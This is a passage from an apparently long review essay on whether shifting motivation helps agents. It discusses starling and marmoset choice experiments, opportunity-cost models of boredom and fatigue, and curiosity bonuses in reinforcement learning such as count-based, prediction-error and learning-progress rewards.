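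In accept-or-reject trials, a bird could peck the food symbol or peck a key that took it straight to the next trial. The best policy was to reject the slower option in each context. If each option appears half the time, after a two-second wait, a bird that accepts both options in the rich context gets 16 pellets a minute, while one that accepts only the 3-second option gets 17.1. In the poor context, the figures are 4.6 and 7.1. Averaged over the two contexts, the selective bird gets 17 per cent more, the same advantage that Freidin and Kacelnik report. A bird following this policy rejects food that would arrive in 8 seconds in the rich context but accepts food that takes 13 seconds in the poor one. As in the marginal value theorem, the forager compares what is in front of it with what it could get elsewhere.

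The coloured light moved the starlings towards this policy. They rejected the 8-second option more often in the rich context (p = 0.049) and accepted the 13-second option more often in the poor one (p = 0.017). But the light made their choices worse when the two options appeared together. Both gave two pellets, so the birds should always have taken the faster one. They preferred it when the light was uninformative, but showed no reliable preference when the light identified the context.

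During the first eight seconds after choosing, the birds pecked more at the 8-second symbol than at the 13-second one, a sign that they expected its food sooner. The light did not change this difference, so it seems to have changed how much they valued the two options but not what they expected from them.

*Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* reports a similar effect with equal delays. Seven starlings chose between two options that both took 10 seconds. One had been the better option in its own context and the other the worse. The birds chose the previously better option 69.7 per cent of the time. Delay still mattered a good deal. When two options had held the same rank in their contexts, the birds chose a 5-second delay over a 10-second one about 80 per cent of the time.

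A mechanism that works well when options appear one at a time could cause these errors. According to *Choosing fast and simply*, each option separately prompts a response in a starling, and the bird takes whichever prompts it sooner, without comparing the two. Starlings accept a lone option faster when it is good relative to what else their surroundings offer. A bird that has learned to hesitate over the 8-second option because something better usually followed may still hesitate over it in a choice where nothing better is available.

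Freidin and Kacelnik argue that the mechanism benefits animals overall because in nature they find food items one at a time far more often than they choose between items side by side. That is plausible for a bird probing grass, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured how much each kind of decision matters to any wild species. Their 17 per cent figure is the difference between two ideal policies in a laboratory schedule, not the extra food that real starlings got by using the light.

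### Paying for useless news

Starlings make a much bigger mistake when one option signals early whether food is coming. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered six starlings two options. One gave food 20 per cent of the time and showed the bird at once whether food would come. The other gave food 50 per cent of the time, but the bird did not find out until the end. Both took ten seconds, and the bird could not use the early information to do anything else in the meantime. By the last sessions, the starlings chose the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time, losing 60 per cent of the food they could have had. They went on choosing it when its chance of food fell to 10 per cent.

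The starlings understood the signals. Given a direct choice, they took the signal for certain food over the uncertain signals more than 80 per cent of the time, and almost never took the one for no food.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from hunting prey that can escape. In the wild, a predator that learns at once that its prey will get away can give up the chase and save time. Not counting the time needed to find prey, it spends ten seconds per catch on the informative option, because it chases only the prey it will catch. On the other option it spends twenty seconds per catch, because half of its ten-second chases fail. In a test that supports this explanation, the preference for the informative option disappeared when the news came only just before the outcome, too late to have saved a predator any time.

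However, this explanation works only if the birds use a shortcut. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that animals choosing between two foods ignore search time because it is the same for both. Search time does affect which option is better. If finding each prey takes s seconds, a predator that can abandon hopeless chases catches 0.2/(s + 2) prey per second on the informative option and 0.5/(s + 10) on the other, so the informative option is better only if s is below about 3.3 seconds. A preference this strong would therefore be a good policy for a predator that finds prey quickly, but a bad one for a predator that has to search for a long time.

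### When hunger changes the best choice

The forager's own condition can also reverse its best choice. Suppose a small bird needs reserves of 10 units at dusk to survive the night, and has time for one more meal. One bush offers 4 units for certain, and another offers 8 units or nothing with equal chances. If the bird has 7 units, it should take the certain food, which guarantees its survival. If it has 3 units, the certain food would leave it at 7 and it would die, so it should gamble. The bird's preference between the bushes depends on its reserves, but in both cases it chooses the bush that gives it the best chance of surviving.

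Hunger can matter even when an animal's survival doesn't depend on the choice. Schuck-Paim and colleagues assume that each extra unit of food benefits an animal less the more it already has. If the benefit were the square root of reserves, gaining 5 units instead of 3 would be worth √9 − √7 ≈ 0.35 to a bird with 4 units, but only √25 − √23 ≈ 0.20 to a bird with 20. The hungrier bird loses more by choosing poorly, so it should choose the larger amount more reliably.

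This could explain some apparent irrationality in other species. In one experiment, grey jays chose between a single raisin 30 centimetres inside a tube and three raisins 70 centimetres inside another, where the birds presumably felt less safe. Jays that had earlier chosen between identical single raisins took the three raisins more often than jays that had earlier chosen between one raisin and three. By then, the first group had collected about 25 raisins each and the second about 62. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that the birds with smaller hoards had more reason to take a risk, which could explain the difference without any effect of irrelevant past options.

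They reinterpret an experiment with hummingbirds in the same way. The birds preferred the richest artificial flowers to the second richest more strongly after the experimenters added a poorer kind. They made about a fifth of their visits to the poorer flowers, so they probably took in energy more slowly, which could have strengthened their preference for the richest. Nobody had measured the birds' condition in either experiment, so these explanations remain conjectures.

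Their own experiment with starlings is better evidence, because they controlled how much the birds ate. Regularity seemed to fail when they compared sessions in which the birds had eaten different amounts. But when they compared two-option trials with three-option trials from the same sessions, the third option made no detectable difference.

Hunger could easily be used to explain away any odd choice, because some experiments have found that hungrier animals are more willing to wait for a larger reward and others have found the opposite. Schuck-Paim and colleagues accept that the direction is hard to predict and do not claim that hunger explains every reported inconsistency. Because the explanation fits either result, evidence for it has to come from experiments that hold hunger constant, as theirs did.

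Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, varied hunger directly. Six marmosets, which are small monkeys, each chose twice between every pair of five foods in three conditions: an hour after lunch, just before lunch, and just before lunch on a day without breakfast. Yamada counted how often a monkey's choices among three foods formed a circle, such as banana over white bread, white bread over steamed cake, and steamed cake over banana. Random choices would form circles 25 per cent of the time. The marmosets' choices did so 15.8 per cent of the time after lunch, 15.4 per cent before lunch, and 5.4 per cent before lunch when they had missed breakfast.

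Yamada found no significant difference in each monkey's food preferences across the three conditions, but how reliably the monkeys chose the foods they preferred did change. If a monkey slightly prefers apple to bread and bread to banana, and sometimes picks the food it likes less, some of its choices will form circles even though its ranking stays the same. A full monkey loses little by choosing carelessly. Yamada also suggests that full monkeys may use the opportunity to check what other foods are worth. Both explanations are compatible with a fixed goal.

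The evidence that the rankings stayed the same is not strong. The marmosets' food scores correlated at only 0.40 to 0.53 between conditions, and with two trials per pair, Yamada could have missed a moderate change. But the marmosets came closest to one stable ranking when food mattered most to them, which counts against the idea that needier animals are less consistent.

### Animals that keep to one ranking

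Several experiments that looked for inconsistent choices did not find them. In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik trained starlings on five options with different delays to food, or six with different chances of food, then offered them two or three options at a time. The birds' choices satisfied a demanding condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a bird chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Adding a third option did not change the birds' preferences between the other two.

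Bateson (2002) also found no violations of transitivity or regularity in starlings' choices. However, the birds preferred their favourite option to their second favourite more strongly when a third option was present, which violates only the stricter constant-ratio rule.

Consistency can bring direct benefits. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave male flies a choice between females from different genetic lines. The males' choices formed a transitive ranking, and following it led them to father more offspring. Selection should favour a stable ranking where some options are better than others.

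The roundworm *C. elegans* clearly violates regularity. When worms could move towards either of two odours or a neutral liquid, about twice as many chose the first odour as the second. When a third odour replaced the neutral liquid, about twice as many chose the second odour as the first, although only about 10 per cent went to the third. A group of worms with different but fixed rankings could not produce this result. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces such reversals to interactions between odours inside single sensory neurons. The third odour appears to change how strongly the worm responds to the other two, so the reversal may come from its senses rather than from a change in what it seeks.

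### Whether foragers' goals shift

Freidin and Kacelnik tested the starlings that chose badly between 8 and 13 seconds in both the rich and the poor context. Their choices did not differ significantly (p = 0.17), so there is little evidence that the birds had a different goal in each context, though a test with eight birds could have missed a small difference. The birds seem to have attached a value to each symbol while learning about it and kept that value wherever they met the symbol later. Fixed values like these always produce a consistent ranking, even though this one undervalued the 8-second option and the birds got less food as a result. The starlings that gave up food for useless information also kept to one preference almost without exception.

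An animal can therefore be coherent and still choose badly, and the forager with the vanishing items does as well as possible even though it chooses in circles. So neither poor choices nor circular ones reliably show that an animal's goals are inconsistent. Foraging is good evidence for the weak claim, that shifting motivation can help an agent, only if "motivation" means an animal's current inclination to stay, leave, gamble or reject. These inclinations should change with travel time, hunger and the quality of the surroundings. The forager's final aim doesn't have to change in any of the models, which is a problem for the strong claim that a capable agent needs such a change.

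Kacelnik helped to run most of these starling experiments, both those that found costly choices and those that found consistent ones, so results from other laboratories would be especially useful. A bigger limitation is that almost all of the experiments offered the animals only food. A caged starling choosing between pellets after 8 seconds and pellets after 13 cannot choose instead to sing, court a mate or watch for hawks. If its goals do conflict or change, that is more likely to show when it chooses between feeding and these other activities than when it chooses between two piles of the same food.

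## Boredom and fatigue as signals of opportunity cost

A person working at a desk could be doing many other things. To decide well whether to carry on, she needs some idea of what the best of them is worth. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) proposed in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* that the brain makes such estimates and that people feel them as mental effort.

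Their explanation starts with executive functions, the mental abilities used to concentrate, plan and resist impulses, which can serve only a few tasks at once. A student who is using them for algebra can't also use them to write to a friend, so the algebra has an opportunity cost. On this account, her brain weighs the benefits of the algebra against its costs, including this one, and she feels the result as effort. The unpleasant feeling then leads her to give the algebra less attention and, other things being equal, she does it worse.

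Suppose the algebra is worth 5 points a minute to her, and the best alternative in an empty library is worth 2. If she puts her phone on the desk and reading messages is worth 4, the algebra's advantage shrinks from 3 points to 1. The algebra should now feel harder, although the problems are the same. If her parents promise her a treat for finishing, the advantage grows again and continuing should feel easier.

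Kurzban and colleagues wrote mainly about effort, but other researchers have extended the idea to boredom and fatigue. Such feelings could also reflect more direct costs. *When do we experience effort?* gives as examples burning energy and damaging one's body. Including these costs would let one account cover both mental and physical effort.

### Does mental energy run out?

An older theory, ego depletion, holds that self-control uses up a limited resource. Its supporters typically gave people a demanding task and found that they did worse on a second one. Many suggested that the resource was glucose.

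This theory has fared badly. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues published a replication by 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, in which the demanding task lowered later performance by only about 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) point out that vision is among the brain's largest uses of glucose, so if the glucose version were right, recognising faces should tire people more than long multiplication does.

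The failed replications are awkward for Kurzban and colleagues too, because worse performance after mental work was one thing they set out to explain. But their account can accommodate a small effect more easily, because if no resource runs out, a few minutes of hard work need not affect the next task at all.

*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* accepts that opportunity costs matter, but adds that the brain's processing units for effortful work gradually weaken with use. Experiments that last a few minutes can't rule this out, since the weakening might take hours.

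### Boredom as the value of exploring

Agrawal and colleagues argue that any complete opportunity-cost theory has to specify which alternatives a person is giving up, and why their value rises as time passes. They concentrate on actions that sacrifice reward now to gain information that will bring more reward later. In their model, the full value of an action is

expected reward + value of information.

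The expected reward depends on what the agent already knows. The value of information is roughly the expected improvement each time the agent faces the same choice again, multiplied by the number of times it will do so. Suppose a commuter thinks an untried route has a one in four chance of saving eight minutes. Trying it once will save an expected two minutes on each later trip, since the commuter can always go back to the old route. With 200 trips left, the information is worth 400 minutes, but with five trips left before the commuter moves house, it is worth only ten.

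In most realistic situations nobody can calculate the value of information exactly, so designers of learning agents use approximations. Agrawal and colleagues quote a well-known one, the upper confidence bound, which gives each task a bonus of

√(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the total number of trials so far and nᵢ is the number the agent has spent on task i. The bonus is a rough measure of how uncertain the agent still is about a task.

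Suppose an agent has completed 100 trials, 95 on task one and 5 on task two. The bonuses are √(9.21/95) = 0.31 for task one and √(9.21/5) = 1.36 for task two, so the agent switches to task two unless task one's average reward is at least 1.05 higher. The standard formula assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so in that case no difference in average reward could keep the agent on task one.

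But the agent will not stay on task two for long. If task one always gives a reward of 0.9 and task two always gives 0.1, the agent chooses task two only when its bonus is at least 0.8 higher than task one's.

| Trials so far | Trials on task two | How much higher task two's bonus is | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.046 | 3 trials of task two |
| 103 | 8 | 0.764 | 17 trials of task one |
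| 120 | 8 | 0.802 | 1 trial of task two |
| 121 | 9 | 0.740 | 38 trials of task one |
| 159 | 9 | 0.801 | 1 trial of task two |

Each trial of task two lowers that task's bonus, and each trial of task one slowly raises it again, so the agent keeps switching between the two tasks. Its only aim throughout is to earn as much as possible, though an observer might think it had grown tired of the better task.

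The visits to task two become rarer because the formula assumes that a task's average reward never changes, so old knowledge remains accurate. If rewards change, that knowledge becomes outdated. Agrawal and colleagues simulate an agent with one option that always gives a reward of 1 and another whose reward starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at random on every trial. The second option's expected reward remains 0, but the longer the agent ignores it, the more likely its actual reward is to have moved far from 0.

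After four moves, for example, the second option yields 2 with probability 4/16, 4 with probability 1/16, and otherwise 0 or less. An agent that tries it gives up a certain 1 for an expected 0, so it loses 1 on average. But the agent can stay with the second option if it turns out to be better, which adds an average of 4/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 3 = 0.44 on each later trial. Trying it is therefore worthwhile if at least three trials remain afterward. If the second option turns out to be worse, the agent returns to the safe one, and its uncertainty about the second option starts to grow again.

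Agrawal and colleagues propose that people feel the rising value of exploring as boredom. Someone who has mastered a task has nothing left to learn from it, while other tasks become steadily more uncertain. An impossible task can also be boring, because a person learns nothing from it however long they try.

### Fatigue as the value of thinking

People can also improve their later choices without gathering new information. A chess player who knows the rules still has to work out what they imply in a given position. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that rest gives the brain time for this kind of work and that fatigue is the feeling that such work has become more valuable than acting.

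Their main example comes from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. When a rat runs through a maze, certain hippocampal cells fire when it reaches particular places. When the rat stops to rest, the same cells often fire in sequences that trace routes through the maze, a process called replay. Replay rarely happens while the rat is running, so the rat has to give up some running time for it.

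The model puts a price on this time. Let B be the improvement in future reward that the agent expects from one step of replay, V the value of acting immediately, γ the factor by which a reward shrinks if it comes one action later, and τ the time a step of replay takes compared with an action. Replay is worthwhile when

γ^τ · B − (1 − γ^τ) · V > 0.

The first term is the improvement, slightly discounted because it comes after the replay, and the second is the loss from acting later. Agrawal and colleagues estimate from recordings in rats that replay runs about 25 times as fast as movement, so τ = 0.04. If V is 10 and γ is 0.9, a step of replay is worthwhile when it adds more than about 0.04 to future reward. If replay were as slow as acting, it would have to add more than 1.1.

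A simulated agent learning a route through a grid to a reward did not replay at all on its first attempt, because it didn't yet know anything about the reward. It then replayed a great deal, and stopped once it knew the route so well that more replay could not help. It replayed much less in an easier grid, which matches the common experience that harder tasks are more tiring.

Helton and Russell found that people did better at a long vigilance task after a rest than after continuing without a break. When people did another task during the break, they benefited less the more it resembled the original. Agrawal and colleagues explain this by supposing that similar tasks occupy the mental machinery that replay needs. A resource theory could also explain it, since a similar task would use up more of the same resource.

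Blain and colleagues had people work for six hours on either easy or hard versions of memory and task-switching exercises. Every half hour, the participants chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. The hard group became more impatient over time, while the easy group did not. Agrawal and colleagues take the impatience as a sign of fatigue, and believe that boredom would have affected the easy group more. Their model ties fatigue to what people can still learn from replay. But performance on the exercises stayed constant throughout the six hours, and if the hard group was no longer improving, it is difficult to see what they still had to learn from replay.

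People's reports also don't neatly separate the two feelings. Milyavskaya and colleagues found that a boring task raised ratings of fatigue more than an effortful one. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this is surprising. They suggest that the rating scale, which ran from "fatigued" to "energized", may have measured something other than fatigue, or that bored people let their minds wander, which tired them.

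### Do people pay to escape boredom?

The model's account of boredom has had more direct tests. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) asked 25 students to predict numbers between 0 and 100 in a series of short games, with more points for closer guesses. In the learnable games, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could discover. In the random games, every number was equally likely. In the certain games, the screen showed each number before the student guessed it.

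The students found the certain games most boring and the learnable games least boring, with the random games in between (p = 0.01). They were also more bored in games where their errors changed little from one trial to the next, which suggests that they were learning little. The change in errors accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in boredom.

In *Same Same but Different*, Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli propose a related theory that boredom arises once a person's errors in predicting reward have become as small as possible. This fits the certain games well but the random games less well, because the students kept making large errors in the random games and still found them duller than the learnable ones.

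In a second experiment, students could press a button at any time to leave a game and start another. Each game could last 100 trials, and students could earn a bonus of up to $7 for their score. They stayed longest in the learnable games, but no one finished any game. In the certain games they could have scored perfectly on every trial, so they gave up money by leaving. Geana and colleagues report 20 participants, but their statistical tests imply 24, so the exact figures are uncertain.

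Leaving a perfect game probably did not help the students earn more later. Geana and colleagues suggest that playing more games might have taught them to recognise the random ones sooner and leave them earlier, but this could hardly make up for losing a perfect score. The students resemble the starlings that gave up food for information they could not use. In both cases, a preference for information may have persisted even when it did not help, because information is usually useful.

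### Boredom when better options are out of reach

If boredom signals opportunity cost, a task should become more boring when the alternatives improve. Geana and colleagues tested this by giving 40 students a simple gambling task for twenty minutes and telling them what they would do afterwards. Some expected to watch an interesting video, and others to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Students who expected a more interesting activity afterwards found the gambling task more boring, and those who were more bored explored its options more.

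The video would start at the same time whatever these students did, so the gambling task did not keep them from it, and the task's true opportunity cost was no higher. The feeling seems to respond to good alternatives a person has in mind, whether or not they are available.

Struk and colleagues (2020) found a similar result. They asked people to sit with only their thoughts to occupy them, either in a bare room or in a room with things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, which they were not allowed to touch. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) reports that people were more bored in the room with the puzzle. A hidden camera showed that many broke the rules by playing with the objects or, in the bare room, getting up and pacing.

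Danckert and Elpidorou point out another possible explanation. A room full of activities may lead people to expect to be busy, and they may be bored because that expectation is not met. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to change what people expected while leaving the same objects in view.

Bored people sometimes choose things they would normally avoid. In other studies, people alone in an empty room gave themselves electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. They did this more often when the experimenters had induced boredom than when the experimenters had induced sadness. A high opportunity cost explains why they wanted to do something else, but not why they chose something painful. The value of information doesn't explain it well either, because they had already felt the shock.

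### Attention deficits and leaving early

If people tend to stay too long with a declining source of reward, those who lose interest sooner might do better. Barack and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Attention deficits linked with proclivity to explore while foraging*, in which 457 people picked virtual berries online for eight minutes. Each bush yielded less as a player picked from it, and moving to a fresh one took time. The players filled in a screening questionnaire for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition that involves distractibility and restlessness.

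Players who screened positive left bushes sooner and collected berries at a higher rate. Güldener and colleagues likewise found that the slowest searchers earned least. In both studies, people tended to stay longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem, and a quicker urge to leave helped correct this.

The study supports the weak claim that shifting motivation helps in some environments. However, the researchers used a screening test, which cannot establish a diagnosis, and did not measure whether the players were bored. The game also suited people who leave early, because there was always another bush and players kept their berries without having to finish the last one. Leaving early can be worse when the reward depends on finishing, and a student who abandons a degree after two years may get little for it.

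### Is boredom a signal of poor engagement?

Danckert and Elpidorou doubt that opportunity cost is the best explanation of boredom. They think a person has a desired level of mental engagement, monitors the actual level, and feels bored when the two differ. Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, develop this idea by comparing it to the way the body keeps its temperature within a narrow range. They add that the desired level can change with experience, and that people learn to foresee boredom and avoid it.

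This theory explains why people are bored both when a task is too easy and when it is too hard. Westgate and Wilson varied the difficulty of a task resembling air traffic control and found the most boredom at the two extremes. In another experiment, people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and won or lost every round. Those who felt they had very much or very little control were the most bored. The sociologist Orrin Klapp proposed an early version of this idea, which traces boredom to too little or too much information, but Danckert and Gopal note that it has had little direct testing. Agrawal and colleagues also predict boredom at both extremes, because neither a trivial task nor an impossible one teaches a person anything.

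Danckert and Elpidorou object that people often have to do things with high opportunity costs, such as filing a tax return. Kurzban and colleagues can answer that the feeling is only one influence on what people do, and that fear of a fine may outweigh it. But if avoiding the fine makes the tax return the best use of the afternoon, every alternative is worth less, and it is unclear why the paperwork should be so boring. They need to add that the mechanism behind boredom gives little weight to distant benefits. Benefits still matter to some extent, since people find a dull task less boring when their performance earns money for charity.

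Danckert and Elpidorou also object that effort and fatigue are said to signal opportunity costs too, yet neither feels like boredom. Agrawal and colleagues give the most developed reply, arguing that fatigue tracks the value of pausing to think, while boredom tracks the value of going elsewhere.

Another difficulty is that bored people struggle to pay attention, and it isn't obvious why a better alternative would cause this. Kurzban and colleagues hold that the function of boredom is to withdraw attention. Danckert and Elpidorou consider this function redundant if lapses of attention are themselves the evidence that opportunity cost is rising. They describe a study in which errors on an attention task at first predicted later boredom, and boredom then also began to predict later errors. If errors can come first, boredom is not the only cause of the lapses.

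A theory of desired engagement can also be circular. People can relax on a beach for hours without getting bored, and Trudel and colleagues explain that people relaxing there want little engagement at the time. Agrawal and colleagues could reply that relaxing has a high expected reward. Both explanations are plausible, but neither predicts anything unless researchers can measure desired engagement or reward before they ask whether the person is bored.

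### Boredom that helps nobody

Trudel and colleagues report that people who are bored much of the time have higher rates of depression and anxiety, use more alcohol and drugs, and are more likely to have gambling problems. They also make more everyday slips, such as pouring orange juice on their cereal. These are correlations, and depression could just as easily cause boredom as result from it. Still, one would not expect these correlations if being bored more often made people better at finding rewarding things to do.

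Danckert and Elpidorou stress that many chronically bored people do not explore. They want to do something else but either start nothing or settle for something they don't much like. If boredom signals that something better is available, it should lead them to it.

The experiments with unavailable alternatives suggest how this can happen. If boredom responds to options that a person only imagines, someone can feel that almost anything would be better and still find no particular activity that is. For example, a man who imagines that a typical evening out is worth 8 will be dissatisfied with a book worth 5, even if every evening out available to him is worth 4. He is right not to go out, but he remains bored. Trudel and colleagues similarly propose that repeated disappointment leaves people with unrealistic expectations of how engaging an activity should be.

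Chronic boredom therefore doesn't refute the idea that boredom is a functional adaptation, just as chronic pain doesn't show that pain is useless. Agrawal and colleagues show that an agent can gain by tracking the value of information, and the students' ratings suggest that boredom tracks something similar. But the case that boredom is an adaptation remains incomplete, because nobody has shown that people who get bored do better in realistic conditions than people who decide when to switch in some other way.

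### Does boredom change what a person wants?

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the agent's goal never changes. Information has value only because it leads to more reward later, so exploring is always an instrumental goal. When the agent gets bored, it redirects its effort, as the bird does when it leaves a depleted bush.

Real people may not work this way. Geana and colleagues suggest that people have come to value information for its own sake, through evolution or individual development. If so, the students who left the certain games had at least two terminal goals: to earn money, and to learn something or avoid monotony. They would still be consistent if they always traded money for interest at the same rate. Researchers could test this by offering people different sums to continue with different dull tasks and checking whether their choices are circular.

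A single ranking of preferences can explain why bored people gave themselves electric shocks they had said they would pay to avoid. This looks more like a change of goal, but the ranking can place "a shock while bored" and "a shock while content" differently, just as it can place lamb differently before and after dinner.

How people prepare for boredom is better evidence. A traveller who packs a novel for a long flight is like the hiker who packs lunch after a large breakfast. A student who asks a friend to hide his phone until he finishes his essay, then begs for it back an hour later, is more like the smoker who gave away his cigarettes. His boredom brings out a real conflict between his goals at different times.

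Over years, boredom might also end a terminal goal. The pianist who gives up music for sailing may have begun by being bored with practice. None of these experiments could detect such a change, because the longest lasted only six hours and the experimenters set the tasks. They support only the weak claim, by showing that boredom redirects people's effort within a session.

Danckert and Elpidorou ask whether to make robots capable of boredom, and expect that such robots would be less efficient workers but more independent learners. The same distinction would apply to these robots. A robot that explores only to learn things that help it do its job still has one goal, while a robot rewarded for escaping monotony has a reason to leave the job even when it has nothing useful to learn elsewhere.

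## Curiosity and other built-in rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a cleaning robot might get reward only for picking up dust. Its designer could also reward it for trying things it has not done before, and it would then explore even when exploring did not lead to more dust. Researchers call this second reward intrinsic because the agent generates it itself, separately from the reward for its task.

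The idea comes from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without getting anything for it. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that evolution probably built in the liking for exploration. Some psychologists thought animals learned to like exploring because it had led to food, but children explore very soon after birth, and exploring keeps its appeal even when it brings no more food.

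### The optimal reward problem

In an earlier paper, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had proposed a way to study why evolution would do this. Suppose a designer judges an agent by some measure F, such as how many worms it eats in its lifetime. The designer may give the agent any reward function r from a set R, and the agent learns from r alone. The best choice is

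r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over all r in R,

where h is the history of everything the agent observes and does while learning from r. The average E covers the environments the agent might face and the chance events within them. For animals, evolution plays the part of the designer and F is reproductive success.

The set R includes the designer's own measure, so the best reward in R can never do worse than that measure. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to see whether it could do better. In one, a bird lives in three short dead-end corridors that join at one side. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see the worm until it gets there. It learns what usually follows each action in each place and always takes the action it predicts will bring the most reward, but it doesn't remember which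 corridors it has checked since its last meal.

The researchers searched for the best reward of the form

r = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part rewards variety. It is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago.

| Reward | a | b | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
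|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best reward, an action the bird has not taken for ten steps earns 0.89, about six times as much as eating a worm. Yet this bird eats far more worms than one rewarded only for eating, which expects worms where it found them before, so it gets stuck and stops searching.

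In another simulation, food was available only in the second half of the agent's life, inside boxes that it had to open. The best reward made opening boxes slightly more rewarding than most other things a hungry agent could do, so the agent played with the boxes from the start and already knew how to get the food when it appeared. Some other rewards made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents did not always stop to eat.

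### Why limited agents benefit

The bird benefits from a reward for variety because its memory is poor. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compares it with a bird that keeps track of which corridors it has checked. In runs of 200,000 steps, the bird with the better memory ate a worm about every 9 steps, while the forgetful bird with the best reward for variety ate one about every 13.

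They also tested birds that could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A bird that planned at least eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, and no reward worked better for it than the reward for eating. A bird that didn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. For birds between these extremes, rewarding variety helped a lot, because it kept them moving around until a worm came within range. In some cases it helped as much as planning two steps further.

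Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's measure, and that the possible gain shrinks as the limits relax. Singh and colleagues report that the economists Samuelson and Swinkels made a similar argument about people. In their argument, someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, but someone without that understanding would leave more by also wanting food and sex.

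If the conjecture is right, uncertainty alone does not create a need for curiosity. The bird with the better memory is also uncertain about where the worm is, but it can use what it knows to search well. The conjecture implies that better memory or planning can sometimes replace curiosity. But all real agents have limits, so curiosity may still be useful to capable ones.

Finding a good reward also takes work. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions in the box experiment. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call such results "weak mitigation" because they show only that helpful rewards exist.

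### Three ways to measure curiosity

Most designers do not search thousands of rewards. They add a standard bonus for exploring, usually based on one of three quantities.

A visit-count bonus, such as the upper confidence bound, is larger for things the agent has done less often. A simpler version, which Sorg and colleagues used in another maze, is

1/(n + 1),

where n is the number of times the agent has already taken the action in that place.

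A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for being wrong about what happens next. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the formula for a well-known version from 2017,

‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ(s′) is a list of numbers describing the agent's next situation and φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of those numbers.

A learning-progress bonus rewards the agent for getting better at predicting:

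earlier prediction error − later prediction error.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One always lights a lamp, and the other lights it half the time at random. The agent first predicts a 50 per cent chance of light from each button and adjusts its predictions as it goes. Its error is the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome (1 if the lamp lights, 0 if it doesn't). In the table, the random button is assumed to have lit the lamp on exactly half the presses so far, and learning progress is measured over the next two presses.

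| Presses of the button so far | Visit-count bonus, either button | Prediction error, reliable button | Prediction error, random button | Learning progress, reliable button | Learning progress, random button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0 |

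All three bonuses for the reliable button fade as the agent gets used to it. If a third button appeared, the agent would switch to it, just as a bored person looks for something new. The agent's rule for what counts as interesting would stay the same.

Some bonuses don't fade to zero. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues) defines the novelty of a place as −log p, where p is roughly the share of the agent's time spent there so far. An agent that has divided its time equally among 100 places still gets a novelty of about 4.6 (using natural logarithms) in each of them. The bonus therefore never stops rewarding exploration, and it is always largest in the places where the agent has spent the least time.

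### The noisy TV problem

An agent's prediction error for the random button never falls, because random outcomes can't be predicted. An agent that seeks prediction error will therefore keep pressing the button long after it has nothing left to learn from it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that watches a flickering screen forever.

Learning progress largely avoids the problem because the agent does not get better at predicting noise. Over a few presses, a run of luck might look like progress, so the agent needs to average over many. A related measure, information gain, rewards the agent for how much each observation changes its beliefs. In the example, one more press of the random button yields an information gain of 0.0035 after ten presses but only 0.00005 after a hundred, so the agent keeps pressing it for a while and then moves on.

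In another method, random network distillation, the agent learns to predict the numbers that a fixed neural network with random settings produces for each situation. The network always gives the same numbers for the same situation, so familiar situations become predictable even if the agent reached them by chance. But a screen that never repeated an image could still keep attracting the agent.

In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, agents that sought surprising outcomes spent much of their time in a room where actions had random results. Agents that sought information gain eventually had nothing left to learn and moved at random, which could make them slow to notice a later change.

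### Which curiosity suits which world

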